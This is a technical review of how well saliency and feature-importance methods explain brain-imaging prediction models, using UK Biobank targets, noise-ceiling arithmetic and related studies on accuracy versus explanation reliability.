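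SmoothGrad's TPR is too close to 1 for a correlation to mean much. A region can stay in the top three of 191 while the map around it gets considerably worse. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of the map's score inside the region, would reveal such a decline. But in the study's main figure, Siegel and colleagues rescaled RMA separately for each target, so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If SmoothGrad were the best method for both the caudate and the insular gyrus, with an RMA of 0.8 for the caudate and 0.4 for the insular gyrus, the figure would show 1 for both. The rescaling makes the methods easy to compare on one target but hides whether a method gets worse on harder ones. The original values are in a separate data file.

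### Groups with high and low accuracy

Siegel and colleagues write that SmoothGrad's performance held "across models with different levels of predictive accuracy". To support this, they sorted some of their targets into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group and compared the average RMA. They sorted the numerical targets by the average size of the errors and the artificial diseases by the share of people the network classified correctly. These are the two groups, with the R² values added:

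| Type | High-accuracy group | Low-accuracy group |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Caudate (0.88) | Hippocampus (0.72) |
| Thickness | Postcentral gyrus (0.51) | Short insular gyrus (0.27) |
| Area | Orbital gyrus (0.46) | – |
| High-contrast structure | Brain stem (0.77) | Lateral ventricle (0.71) |
| Artificial disease | Gyrus rectus and caudate (accuracy 0.83) | Postcentral gyrus and hippocampus (accuracy 0.80) |

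The high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups barely differ in R². The high-accuracy group includes a target with an R² of 0.46, and the low-accuracy group includes targets at 0.72 and 0.71. Single-region targets have an average R² of 0.66 in the high-accuracy group and 0.57 in the low-accuracy group. Having the same RMA in both groups is therefore weak evidence that a method works on difficult targets.

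The overlap probably results from a sensible decision to balance the groups by target type. According to the supplement, the groups for large and small targets each contain one target of every type, so that type does not distort the comparison. The accuracy groups seem to follow the same plan, with the better-predicted member of each pair in the high group. The gyrus rectus, with an R² of 0.41, should then be paired with the orbital gyrus, but it is missing from the low group and no reason is given in the supplement. Including it would have widened the gap between the averages only from 0.09 to 0.13.

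The same pairs allow a fairer comparison of TPR and FPR than the correlations do. Grad-CAM scored higher on the better-predicted target in all three pairs in the earlier table (0.84 against 0.06 for volume, 0.14 against 0.00 for thickness and 0.68 against 0.61 for area). LRP had fewer false alarms on the better-predicted target in two of the three pairs. This is only a hint that prediction and explanation may improve together for these methods, because three pairs would all point the same way by chance one time in four. The gaps are also weak evidence, because Grad-CAM's scores for the two brightness targets differ by 0.71 even though their R² is the same.

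Siegel and colleagues also report that SmoothGrad's average RMA was significantly higher than that of every version of LRP and Grad-CAM (p < 0.00001). They based the margin of error on the variation between people, and with thousands of test scans, this establishes that SmoothGrad did better on these targets. It does not show whether SmoothGrad's lead depends on difficulty, or how the methods would compare on other targets, since the sample size for that comparison is the number of targets.

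Each target also seems to have had only one trained network of each design, since the supplement mentions several sets of starting weights only for the networks that predict age. Equally accurate networks can use different parts of the brain, so Grad-CAM might score differently on a second network for the putamen. Testing more people would not reveal this variation, because every test scan goes through the same network.

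Siegel and colleagues repeated the analysis with DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the output of all the earlier layers in its block. They kept the training procedure the same and adapted LRP to the new design. The DenseNets predicted about as well as the ResNets, and the pattern of RMA scores was similar, with SmoothGrad doing well at every stage and LRP and Grad-CAM doing badly. The main result is therefore unlikely to be specific to ResNet-50. The repetition is less informative about the effect of difficulty, because R² hardly changed. The supplement lists no TPR or FPR for the DenseNets, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM again missed the putamen in particular.

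### What else changes with difficulty

R² ranges from 0.72 to 0.88 for the deep structures in the table and from 0.27 to 0.51 for the cortical targets. Because the two ranges do not overlap, any trend from easy to hard targets could be due to some other difference between the deep structures and the cortex.

A small brain region is a smaller target for an explanation method, and may also be harder for a network to measure. Siegel and colleagues classed the pallidum, caudate, insular gyrus and gyrus rectus as small for their type, and the putamen, hippocampus, postcentral gyrus and orbital gyrus as large. Grad-CAM's average TPR was 0.54 for the small regions and 0.22 for the large ones. This is surprising because Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse, and it suggests that resolution is not the method's only problem. The scans were all aligned to one template, so each region falls in roughly the same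 grid cells in everyone. A region's position in the grid may therefore affect whether Grad-CAM finds it.

A structure that contrasts strongly with its surroundings may be easy for a network to measure and for an explanation method to mark. Prediction and explanation would then improve together even if neither affected the other. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added artificial lesions to brain scans and could control their brightness. They point out that brighter lesions make both prediction and explanation easier.

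Clark and colleagues consider this a general danger. They note that real lesions in MRI scans often stand out from the surrounding tissue, as cancerous cells do in microscope images, so a method that only marks conspicuous things will seem to explain the prediction. They recommend rechecking earlier successes for this coincidence and warn that conspicuous artificial lesions may inflate scores in tests where the location is known. In the work by Siegel and colleagues, the brain stem and ventricles have the strongest contrast, and both have R² values above 0.7. LRP also did unusually well on the ventricles, so adding these targets to the table could produce a correlation that is really due to contrast.

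The same scoring rule, with the same smoothing and 2 mm margin, may not treat all targets equally, because they are different kinds of measurement. The brightness of the pallidum depends on every voxel inside it. The volume of the caudate depends on where its border lies, and the thickness of a gyrus depends on the distance between two surfaces only a few millimetres apart. A faithful map would probably fill the pallidum but concentrate on the edge of the caudate.

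Some marks far from a corrected target could be faithful, because the network may need to compare the region with the rest of the brain. It may need this comparison more for the cortical targets, which lost more components in the correction than most of the deep ones. That would raise the FPR on hard targets even if the explanation method worked correctly.

Unlike the other factors, measurement errors can lower R² without changing the region or the scan. These errors are probably larger for the cortex.

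### How noise limits R²

Suppose that a measured value y is the sum of a real part t and an error e that is unrelated to t and to anything in the scan. Scale y to have a variance of 1, and let r be the share of the variance that is real. Then t has a variance of r and e has a variance of 1 − r. A perfect network would predict t exactly, but it could not predict e, so its squared error would average 1 − r. Its R² would be:

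R² = 1 − (1 − r)/1 = r

If 60% of a target's variance is real, no network can be expected to score above 0.6. An imperfect network scores lower still. If it explains a share q of the real part, the error from that part is (1 − q) × r, and

R² = 1 − [(1 − q) × r + (1 − r)] = q × r

The insular gyrus has an R² of 0.27, which could arise in very different ways:

| Share of the target that is real (r) | Share of the real part that the network explains (q) | R² |
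|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

If r is 0.3, the network has learned the insular gyrus about as well as the other network has learned the caudate, and only the poor quality of the measurements keeps its score low. SmoothGrad's success would then be no more remarkable than its success on the caudate. If r is 0.9, the network has learned little about the gyrus, and finding the region from such a weak network would be impressive. R² alone does not distinguish these cases, so it is uncertain how severe a test the hard targets are.

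Correcting a target also raises its share of noise. If the components explain a share S of the raw measure's variance but none of its error, the real share of the corrected target is:

r_corrected = (r − S)/(1 − S)

When 90% of a measure's variance is real and the rest is noise, removing real variance it shares with the rest of the brain leaves a noisier target. The target is 80% real if the shared part is half of the total variance, and 50% real if it is four fifths. Two equally reliable raw measures can therefore become one easy and one hard target because they share different amounts of variance with the rest of the brain.

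The limit is strict only if the errors are unrelated to the scan. A network that learned to reproduce some of the measuring software's errors could score above r. The limit applies more cleanly to a behavioural test, where the error may come from a person having a bad day. Dafflon, Moraczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, started from this limit when they predicted behavioural traits from brain activity. They condensed the traits into a smaller set of underlying variables and found that only the first five reappeared reliably in different samples. Models that used just those five predicted the original traits about as well as models that used all the variables.

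Repeated measurements can help to estimate r, because the correlation between two measurements of the same people shows how much of the variation is stable. UK Biobank has scanned some volunteers twice, so researchers could estimate r for each corrected target. If those people really changed between scans, the estimate would be somewhat too low.

### Changing the difficulty without changing the region

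A cleaner experiment would keep one region and make its target harder to predict. The caudate is a good choice because its R² of 0.88 leaves plenty of room to fall. Scale the corrected volume to a variance of 1, and add to each person's value a random number that has nothing to do with the scan. If the random numbers also have a variance of 1, half the variance of the new target is noise, and the highest R² to expect from the same network is 0.88 × 0.5, or 0.44. In general it is 0.88/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the noise:

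| Variance of added noise | Share from the original target | Expected R² | Existing target with the same R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | Volume of caudate |
| 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.74 | Brightness of pallidum or putamen |
| 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.51 | Thickness of postcentral gyrus |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | – |
| 2.26 | 0.31 | 0.27 | Thickness of short insular gyrus |

The caudate's size and contrast, the scans and the number of components removed would all stay the same. LRP's FPR is 0.53 for the caudate and 0.98 for the insular gyrus. If the caudate's FPR stayed near 0.53 while noise lowered R² to 0.27, the insular gyrus's high FPR would have to come from something about that gyrus or its measurement. If the caudate's FPR rose towards 0.98, the difficulty of predicting the target would be the likely cause.

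One version of the experiment uses the existing caudate network without retraining and adds the noise only to the values it is tested against. The average squared error rises from 0.12 to 1.12 and the variance of the target rises from 1 to 2, so R² falls by half, to 1 − 1.12/2 = 0.44. The network and the scans have not changed, so the maps are exactly the same and just as faithful as before.

Noise in the training values can affect the maps, because it affects what the network learns. Training minimises the squared error, and the best way to do this is still to predict the original values, since nothing in the scan predicts the noise. With unlimited data the network would end up the same as before, but with 36,608 people some of the noise will affect the weights. To measure this effect, researchers could train the network on noisy values and test it on the original ones. An R² that stayed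 near 0.88 would mean that the network still predicted well despite the noise in its training values.

A smaller training set would also weaken the network, but without adding noise to the target. Comparing this with adding noise could show whether an explanation method performs worse because the target values are noisy or only because the network has learned too little.

The experiment would also take less computing time than testing more regions. Researchers would need about 105 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.27 between R² and a method's score. UK Biobank has enough measures, but Siegel and colleagues needed about two days to train each 18-layer network, so training 105 would take about 210 days on the same equipment. Training three networks at each of five noise levels would take about 30 days.

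### Studies that vary noise or training data

No published study appears to have added noise to a brain measure in this way and then scored the maps. The closest work on the noise itself is by Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*. They predicted age, grip strength and two cognitive scores from functional connectivity, which describes how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. They then replaced each person's score with a mixture of the score and random noise. With both scaled to a variance of 1, the mixture is:

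new score = ρ × original + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here ρ is the correlation between the new scores and the original ones, and ρ² is the share of the new scores' variance that comes from the originals. Adding noise to the caudate's volume, with the same variance as the volume itself, gives a ρ of about 0.71. Gell and colleagues used 11 values of ρ, from 0.99 down to 0.5, and made 100 noisy versions of the scores at each.

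The original cognitive scores and grip strength have a reliability of about 0.9, so about 90% of their variance is stable between tests. R² for these three measures was between 0.19 and 0.23. When noise reduced the reliability to about 0.6, R² fell by about half, to between 0.10 and 0.12. The formula q × r predicts a fall of only about a third if q stays the same. The extra loss suggests that the models also learned less from the noisy scores, which is plausible with about 550 people.

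Predictive performance also varied by chance. For grip strength at a reliability of 0.46, R² ranged from −0.01 to 0.12 across the 100 noisy versions, although all had the same amount of noise. The range would probably be narrower with tens of thousands of brain scans, but an experiment on the caudate should still repeat each level of noise several times.

Gell and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using UK Biobank. Models trained on 652 people whose age values had a reliability of 0.81 predicted age about as well as models trained on 4,450 people whose age values had a reliability of 0.49 (average R² of 0.15 and 0.14). The study did not include maps, so it cannot show whether models with the same R² would also have equally faithful explanations.

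Adebayo and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the labels are shuffled and contain no information. They tested nothing between true and fully shuffled labels, and they had no known location to score the maps against.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment*, both varied the amount of training data and scored the explanations. Their networks had to detect which 30-second pulse recordings, made with a light sensor on the skin, were spoiled by movement or other interference. They trained 25 networks of the same design, five each on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% of the data. One score, which they call congruence, is the share of the explanation that falls within the stretches an expert had marked as spoiled in the test recordings. It is calculated the same way as RMA.

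Congruence correlated with accuracy at 0.48. Three other scores, which measured how well the explanation separated spoiled stretches from clean ones, correlated with accuracy at 0.46, 0.33 and 0.06. Zhang and colleagues ran six of these tests, and none of the results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With 25 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.10 to 0.73. More training data may well have improved both accuracy and explanations, but the study was too small to estimate by how much.

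There were exceptions. Some networks were more than 90% accurate, but their explanations were spread evenly over the recording or concentrated on the clean parts. Other networks' explanations focused on the spoiled stretches, yet the networks classified every recording as clean. Zhang and colleagues trace this misclassification to a badly set constant that the network adds at its last step. The constant doesn't depend on the input, so it can ruin the predictions without affecting a gradient map. Similarly, if a fault added one standard deviation to every prediction of the caudate's volume, R² would fall from 0.88 to −0.12 and the SmoothGrad maps would stay the same.

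The expert marked where the interference was, which may not be what each network used. If a network trained on 5% of the data relied on something else, a faithful explanation would have low congruence with the expert's marks. The correlation may therefore reflect how well the networks learned the task, even if the explanation method was equally faithful for all of them. The caudate experiment has an advantage because masking has already shown that the network cannot predict the target without that region.

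Oliveira and colleagues placed three to five artificial lesions in each two-dimensional brain slice and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The networks had already learned either to classify photographs or to tell male from female brains, and the researchers retrained between one and all five of their blocks of layers. Varying the number of retrained blocks changed accuracy while the images, labels and lesion positions stayed the same, but it also changed the features that the networks kept from their earlier task. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better explanation maps than those first trained on photographs.

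## When better prediction goes with better explanations

The UK Biobank tests had too few targets to show whether better prediction goes with better maps. Studies that compared more targets or more models found that the two often improve together. The strength of the link, and sometimes its direction, depends on whether the researchers varied the target, the algorithm, the training or the individual case. It also depends on what they counted as a good explanation, and few measured faithfulness itself.

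### Targets that are easier to predict

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, tested whether a model that predicts intelligence from brain activity relies on the same connections when trained on different people. They used about an hour of resting scans from each of 958 young adults to measure 70,500 connections between 376 brain regions. They drew 400 unrelated people at random, trained one model on each half of this group and compared the two models' weights, repeating this 100 times.

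Their measure of feature-importance reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Because they standardised the weights first, it equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets. It is 1 if both models have the same pattern of weights and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. These are the averages for ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small:

| Target | Correlation of predicted with actual value | ICC of weights |
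|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Crystallised intelligence (vocabulary) | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Accuracy and reliability rise together down the table. Tian and Zalesky also report a trade-off between the two when the target stays the same but the division of the brain changes. Going from 300 regions to 15 raised the ICC for the cognitive measures from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but lowered accuracy by between 9% and 45%. A likely reason is that 15 regions have only 105 connections between them, whereas 300 have 44,850. Two hundred people are enough to estimate 105 weights fairly well, but large regions average away detail that helps prediction. The number of connections does not fully explain the difference in reliability, because the atlas with 376 regions gave steadier weights than the one with 300.

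Researchers often check the reliability of their weights by comparing models from ten-fold cross-validation. They divide one sample into ten parts and train ten models, leaving out a different part each time. When Tian and Zalesky compared the weights of such models, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was above 0.98. But any two of these models share eight ninths of their training data, so their weights could hardly differ. Comparing models trained on separate groups of people is a much harder test.

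The weights of a linear model are the model, so a list of them is a perfectly faithful explanation even when a low ICC shows that the weights change from one sample to the next. Refitting ridge regression to the same people gave almost identical weights, with an ICC above 0.99. The instability came from the choice of people, so any one set of weights is a poor guide to the brain.

In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on a much larger sample of 5,260 children. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from 87,571 connections. To keep the two halves separate, they sorted the scanning sites into ten groups and divided these into two sets of five in all 126 possible ways.

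The Haufe transformation scores each connection by its covariance with the prediction. With about 2,630 children in each half, the transformed weights had an average ICC of 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The untransformed weights remained unreliable, with an ICC of 0.16 for cognition. Transformed weights from 200 children were more reliable than untransformed weights from 2,630.

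Across the 36 measures, accuracy and reliability correlated at 0.78 for the transformed weights and 0.97 for the untransformed ones. These results come from kernel ridge regression, which predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar connectivity. Three other algorithms gave similar results. These correlations are the best evidence that targets that are easier to predict have more stable explanations, and they cover far more targets than the UK Biobank comparison.

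The link is so close partly because both scores reflect how well a relationship between brain and behaviour in one half of the sample repeats in the other. If it repeats, a model trained on one half will predict well in the other, and models trained on each half will have similar weights. Random error in a questionnaire lowers both scores. Gell and colleagues showed the effect on prediction by adding noise to behavioural scores, and Chen and colleagues showed with a formula that the same noise makes the weights less accurate.

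No known location enters into either score. An explanation method that marked the ventricles for every person and every target would have excellent reliability.

### Different algorithms on the same measures

Chen and colleagues also compared four algorithms within each group of measures. Lasso is a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero, and a random forest averages many decision trees. Each cell gives the average correlation of predicted with actual scores, followed by the ICC of the transformed weights:

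| Algorithm | Cognition | Personality | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.57 | 0.07 / 0.53 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 / 0.68 | 0.07 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 0.38 |
| Lasso | 0.17 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.29 |
| Random forest | 0.20 / 0.76 | 0.06 / 0.55 | 0.02 / 0.26 |

The paper concludes that accuracy and reliability have no clear relationship across algorithms. That is fair, but it isn't evidence that they are unrelated. The rounded figures in the table give correlations of −0.01 for cognition, 0.68 for personality and 0.84 for mental health. With only four algorithms, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

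The table shows that accuracy is a poor way to choose between linear and kernel ridge regression if the goal is a reproducible explanation. For cognition, linear ridge regression predicted considerably better, but its weights were less stable.

### Reliable weights can be wrong

Reliability matters because an explanation that changes with every sample cannot be right each time. Chen and colleagues prove that it is necessary for a low error, but not sufficient. Let t be the correct importance of one connection, s the importance estimated from a particular sample of people, and s̄ the average of s over all possible samples. The error of one estimate has two parts:

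t − s = (t − s̄) − (s − s̄)

Squaring this and averaging over samples gives three terms. The cross term is −2(t − s̄) times the average of (s − s̄), and that average is zero by the definition of s̄. What remains is:

average of (t − s)² = (t − s̄)² + average of (s − s̄)²

or error = bias² + variance. The same holds for many connections if one adds up their errors. High reliability means low variance. The error can never be smaller than the variance, so reliability is necessary, but a large bias can remain when the variance is zero. Three invented procedures, each applied to four samples, show the possibilities when the correct importance is 1:

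| Procedure | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady but right on average | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 1.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Steady but wrong | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Steady and right | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The steady but wrong procedure gives the same result in every sample and has the largest error. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that penalises large weights so heavily that every weight becomes zero. Its weights would be the same in every sample but would provide no information about the brain.

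The correct importance in this proof comes from the true relation between brain and behaviour, not from the model. Bias therefore includes any consistent error in either the model or the explanation method.

Chen and colleagues go on to connect the weights with prediction. If the true relation is linear, the expected squared error on new people is:

prediction error = Var(ε) + average of Δwᵀ C Δw

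Here ε is the part of the target that the inputs cannot predict, Δw is the difference between the true and fitted weights, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, the last term is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so for a given target, a model that predicts better also has weights closer to the true ones.

Brain measures are usually correlated, which weakens this link. Suppose that two connections each have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.98, and that only the first affects the target. The true weights are (1, 0). A model with weights (0, 1) puts all its weight on the connection that has no effect. Δw is then (1, −1), and the squared errors in the weights add up to 2. But Δwᵀ C Δw is only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04, so with no other noise, the model still has an R² of 0.96.

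The same example helps explain why the Haufe transformation makes weights much more reliable. The error in the transformed weights is C Δw, or only (0.02, −0.02). High reliability after the transformation is therefore weak evidence that the models use the same connections, as is the agreement between datasets that Han and colleagues found.

### Models of increasing accuracy

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the target stays fixed and the model improves. They used 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each, with formulas they had written. For each dataset, they trained models until they had three in each of four accuracy bands: 70–75%, 75–80%, 80–85% and 85–90%. They varied the accuracy by changing the models' settings and the amount of training data.

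They then explained the models with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Their direction score measures whether an explanation gets the sign of an effect right. To compute it, they raised or lowered one input and checked whether the explanation's score for that input moved the same way as the true outcome. A direction score of 1 means the two always moved the same way.

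For SHAP, the direction score rose by an average of 0.104 from one band to the next, or about 0.3 from the lowest band to the highest. Better models had explanations that were more informative about the data. But Wang and colleagues compared the explanations with the true formula, not with what the models did, so the rise may come entirely from better models, as with the pulse recordings that Zhang and colleagues studied.

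Their second score, for strength, cannot detect some faults in SHAP. It ranks the inputs by their average SHAP values for the trained model and compares this ranking with the one SHAP gives for the true formula. If SHAP distorts both rankings in the same way, the comparison doesn't reveal the distortion. A model that had learned the formula exactly would get a perfect score even if SHAP ranked the inputs wrongly.

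Even the best models sometimes had poor explanations. SHAP and LIME did well on average, but SHAP's strength score, a rank correlation, fell to about 0.5 in the worst datasets. Among the properties of the data, correlated inputs were the main cause. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another, and found that one input ranked first for one model and eleventh out of twenty for another. The more these models' SHAP rankings agreed, the more accurate the rankings tended to be (r = 0.79 with the strength score), while agreement between the models' predictions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the rankings (r = 0.09).

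Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for an explanation to match the data. The claim that it is necessary depends on their design. They kept the amount of noise the same in every dataset, so a model with low accuracy had missed something that a better model could learn. Noise in the target can also keep accuracy low, in which case Var(ε) in Chen and colleagues' formula is large but Δw may be small.

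*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) reports experiments that made random forests less accurate by removing either cases or input features from the data, then measured how much the importance rankings changed. The accompanying theory suggests that, under certain assumptions, a shortage of cases distorts the rankings more than a shortage of features. A model that predicts poorly because it lacks features may therefore still rank its inputs correctly if it was trained on many people.

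Oliveira and colleagues placed artificial lesions in MRI slices and found a strong correlation between the networks' accuracy and the quality of their explanations. If the lesions in an image covered 400 pixels, they took the 400 pixels with the highest values in the explanation map and calculated the share that lay inside a lesion. They did this only for the 2,371 test images that every network had classified correctly, so mistakes on individual images could not directly lower the explanation scores.

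As baselines, Oliveira and colleagues used the same method to score two edge filters and the maps from a network with random weights, which was 50% accurate. These baselines show how much of a lesion a map could highlight without training.

Explanation maps generally improved as the researchers retrained more of each network, although for some methods they levelled off or became slightly worse towards the end. Networks pre-trained to classify photographs were consistently more accurate than those pre-trained on brain scans, but their maps were worse for every explanation method when the researchers retrained only one or two blocks of layers.

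Oliveira and colleagues suggest that these networks still contained features for objects such as cats and dogs, and that these features affected methods that pass signals back through the layers. They explain the overall correlation by the greater likelihood that an accurate model focuses on the relevant parts of the image, so here too the improvement may come from the networks. The maps also ranged from very good to very poor between images, although the networks had classified all of the images correctly.

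### One decoder and two standards for its maps

An interpretation method can also look better or worse depending on the standard used to judge it, even when the model stays the same. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, trained convolutional networks to tell from brain activity what a person was doing or experiencing. In the first of their three datasets, 44 people moved their fingers, toes or tongue. In the second, 44 people remembered pictures of faces, places, tools or body parts. In the third, 58 people felt heat on the arm or looked at photographs of a former partner or a friend.

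They assessed the maps' biological plausibility by comparing each one with the results of a standard statistical analysis that tests every voxel for a link with the mental state. They assessed faithfulness by testing whether the network could identify the state without the activity in the marked voxels.

SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the more plausible maps, while DeepLift and LRP gave the more faithful ones. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend methods such as DeepLift or LRP for researchers who want to know how the network produces its predictions, and the gradient methods for those who want to know which brain areas are associated with a mental state.

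These findings may agree with the UK Biobank tests more than they appear to, even though SmoothGrad did well in those tests and LRP did badly. Siegel and colleagues gave high scores to maps that marked the region associated with the target, which is close to what Thomas and colleagues call plausibility, and SmoothGrad did well on both measures. LRP did better when the test took information away from the network, as it had for Binder and colleagues on photographs.

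Arras and colleagues' objection to altered images also applies to this removal test. The versions of SmoothGrad also differed. Thomas and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the gradients, so random positive and negative gradients could not cancel out, which may have made their maps noisier.

### Confidence in a single case

A doctor looking at one patient's map needs to know whether that map is trustworthy. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether the network's confidence in its prediction is a useful guide to this. They trained networks to detect ten findings in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and compared the Grad-CAM maps with outlines radiologists had drawn on 668 test images.

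Their main score was the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they do not overlap. They measured confidence as the probability the network gave to the finding. Overlap and confidence were positively correlated for every finding, and the rank correlation for all ten together was 0.29. As probability rose from 0 to 1, the overlap score rose by an average of only 0.11.

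Part of this correlation comes from the scoring. Saporta and colleagues replaced the map with a blank one when the probability fell below a cut-off, so an X-ray with a real finding that the network missed got a low probability and an overlap of exactly 0. Blanking makes sense for a tool that should show nothing when it detects nothing, but it builds some of the link between confidence and map quality into the data. They also ran a simpler test that checked only whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline. In this test, which used only X-rays that contained the finding and left every map unblanked, higher confidence was associated with better maps for only four of the ten findings.

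Good predictions did not guarantee good maps either. The networks detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the average overlap for these devices was 0.16, and the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Maps were generally worse for small or oddly shaped findings, and Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction, but for thin tubes, a confident network's map could still mark the wrong place.

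Nobody can run this test on the UK Biobank networks as they are, because a network trained on squared error doesn't output a measure of its confidence. Suppose the network is given two groups of similar scans. In the first group, the scans are sharp and the people have caudate volumes of 3.5 or 3.7 millilitres. In the second, the scans are blurred and the volumes are 3.0 or 4.2. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 3.6 in both groups. The network has only one output, so it predicts 3.6 for both, even though the likely error is 0.1 for a sharp scan and 0.6 for a blurred one.

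One remedy is to give the network a second output, v, for the variance it expects around its prediction. Training then minimises this loss instead of the squared error:

loss = ½ ln v + (y − ŷ)²/(2v)

The first term discourages a large v, and the second punishes errors that are large compared with v. If the average squared error for a type of scan is e², the average loss is lowest where its slope with respect to v is zero:

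1/(2v) − e²/(2v²) = 0, so v = e²

The network should therefore learn a variance of about 0.01 for the sharp scans and 0.36 for the blurred ones. It can still be wrongly confident about a scan unlike any in its training data. Researchers often also train several networks from different starting weights and measure how much their predictions for that scan disagree.

With such a network for the caudate, researchers could sort the 4,576 test scans by v and compare the maps for the most and least confident tenths, about 458 people each. The target, the region and the weights would be the same in both groups. The researchers would have to match the groups for caudate size, which affects relevance mass accuracy. If LRP marked the ventricles equally often in both groups, a doctor could not use confidence to tell good maps from bad ones.

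### Errors that training leaves in place

Most of these findings fit together if one separates the model's error from the method's. Let t be the true importance of a region for the target, m its importance to the model, and s its score in the map:

s − t = (s − m) + (m − t)

The first difference on the right-hand side is the explanation method's error, and the second is the gap between the model and the brain. Better training usually narrows this gap, although a model that learns to use suppressors can widen it. Training does not necessarily reduce the method's error.

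Suppose the ventricles are irrelevant to the target, but an explanation method always adds 0.2 to their share of the map because it favours sharp borders. A poorly trained network relies on the ventricles for 0.3 of its prediction, so its map gives them 0.5. After more training, the network relies on them for only 0.05, and the map gives them 0.25. The ventricles' share has halved, so anyone who scored the maps against the true location would find that predictive accuracy and explanation quality had risen together. But 0.2 of the remaining 0.25 comes from the method, and would be there even if the network were perfect.

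If a network has learned little about the target, even a perfect explanation method can show little about it. Once the network predicts well, whether the map is right can still depend on the explanation method. So the correlations that Wang and colleagues and Oliveira and colleagues found can be real even though LRP and Grad-CAM fail on well-predicted brain measures.

Researchers can easily infer too much about the brain from stable weights and good predictions. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes a way to add artificial brain-connection data to the training sets of models that predict cognitive traits. Models trained with these data had less variable weights and made better predictions for new people than models trained with data from a standard generator. The paper cites Chen and colleagues on the need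 for low variance and suggests from these results that the important connections "can be identified and sharpened". It then repeats their warning that low variance is not sufficient.

The evidence is weaker than that wording implies. The comparison of weights used repeated cross-validation folds. In Tian and Zalesky's tests, models from overlapping folds agreed almost perfectly even when models from separate groups did not. The artificial data could add to the problem. If the generator exaggerates one connection, every model trained on its output may learn the same exaggeration, which would make the weights both more stable and more biased.

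## Checking an explanation when the true location is unknown

When a model predicts age, disease or cognition, there is no ground-truth region, so researchers can't score an explanation map by how much of it falls in the right place. They can still compare the map with earlier findings, retrain the network to see whether the map stays the same, or delete the marked tissue from the scan to see whether predictions get worse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* reviewed 32 studies and found only four that measured the quality of their explanations numerically. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection or comparison with anatomy or expert opinion, or reported no separate evaluation.

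### Comparing brain-age maps with the literature

Siegel and colleagues trained networks to predict age from the T1-weighted scans of 27,513 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses, using three sets of starting weights. They then made maps for 1,172 other healthy people. For each map, they ranked the atlas's 191 regions as they had for the true positive rate, but kept only the higher-scoring side of each paired region, which left 101. The score is the share of the top 17 regions that also appear in a list of 17 drawn from Walhovd (2011), a paper on how brain structures differ with age.

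Siegel and colleagues report high overlap for SmoothGrad, but whether it is high depends on the baseline. Choosing 17 of the 101 regions at random would match 17 × 17/101, or 2.9 regions on average, an overlap of 0.17. That baseline is probably too low. The atlas divides the cortex of each hemisphere into 74 folds and grooves, which leaves 27 other regions, such as the deep structures, the ventricles and the cerebellum. All 17 regions on the list seem to be among those 27, because the list has a single entry for the whole cerebral cortex. A map that ranked those 27 above the rest, even for reasons unrelated to ageing, and ordered them at random would match 17 × 17/27, or 10.7 regions on average, an overlap of 0.63.

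Five of the 17 entries are ventricles or other fluid. A method that favours sharp borders between fluid and tissue, as LRP may do, would get credit for marking them.

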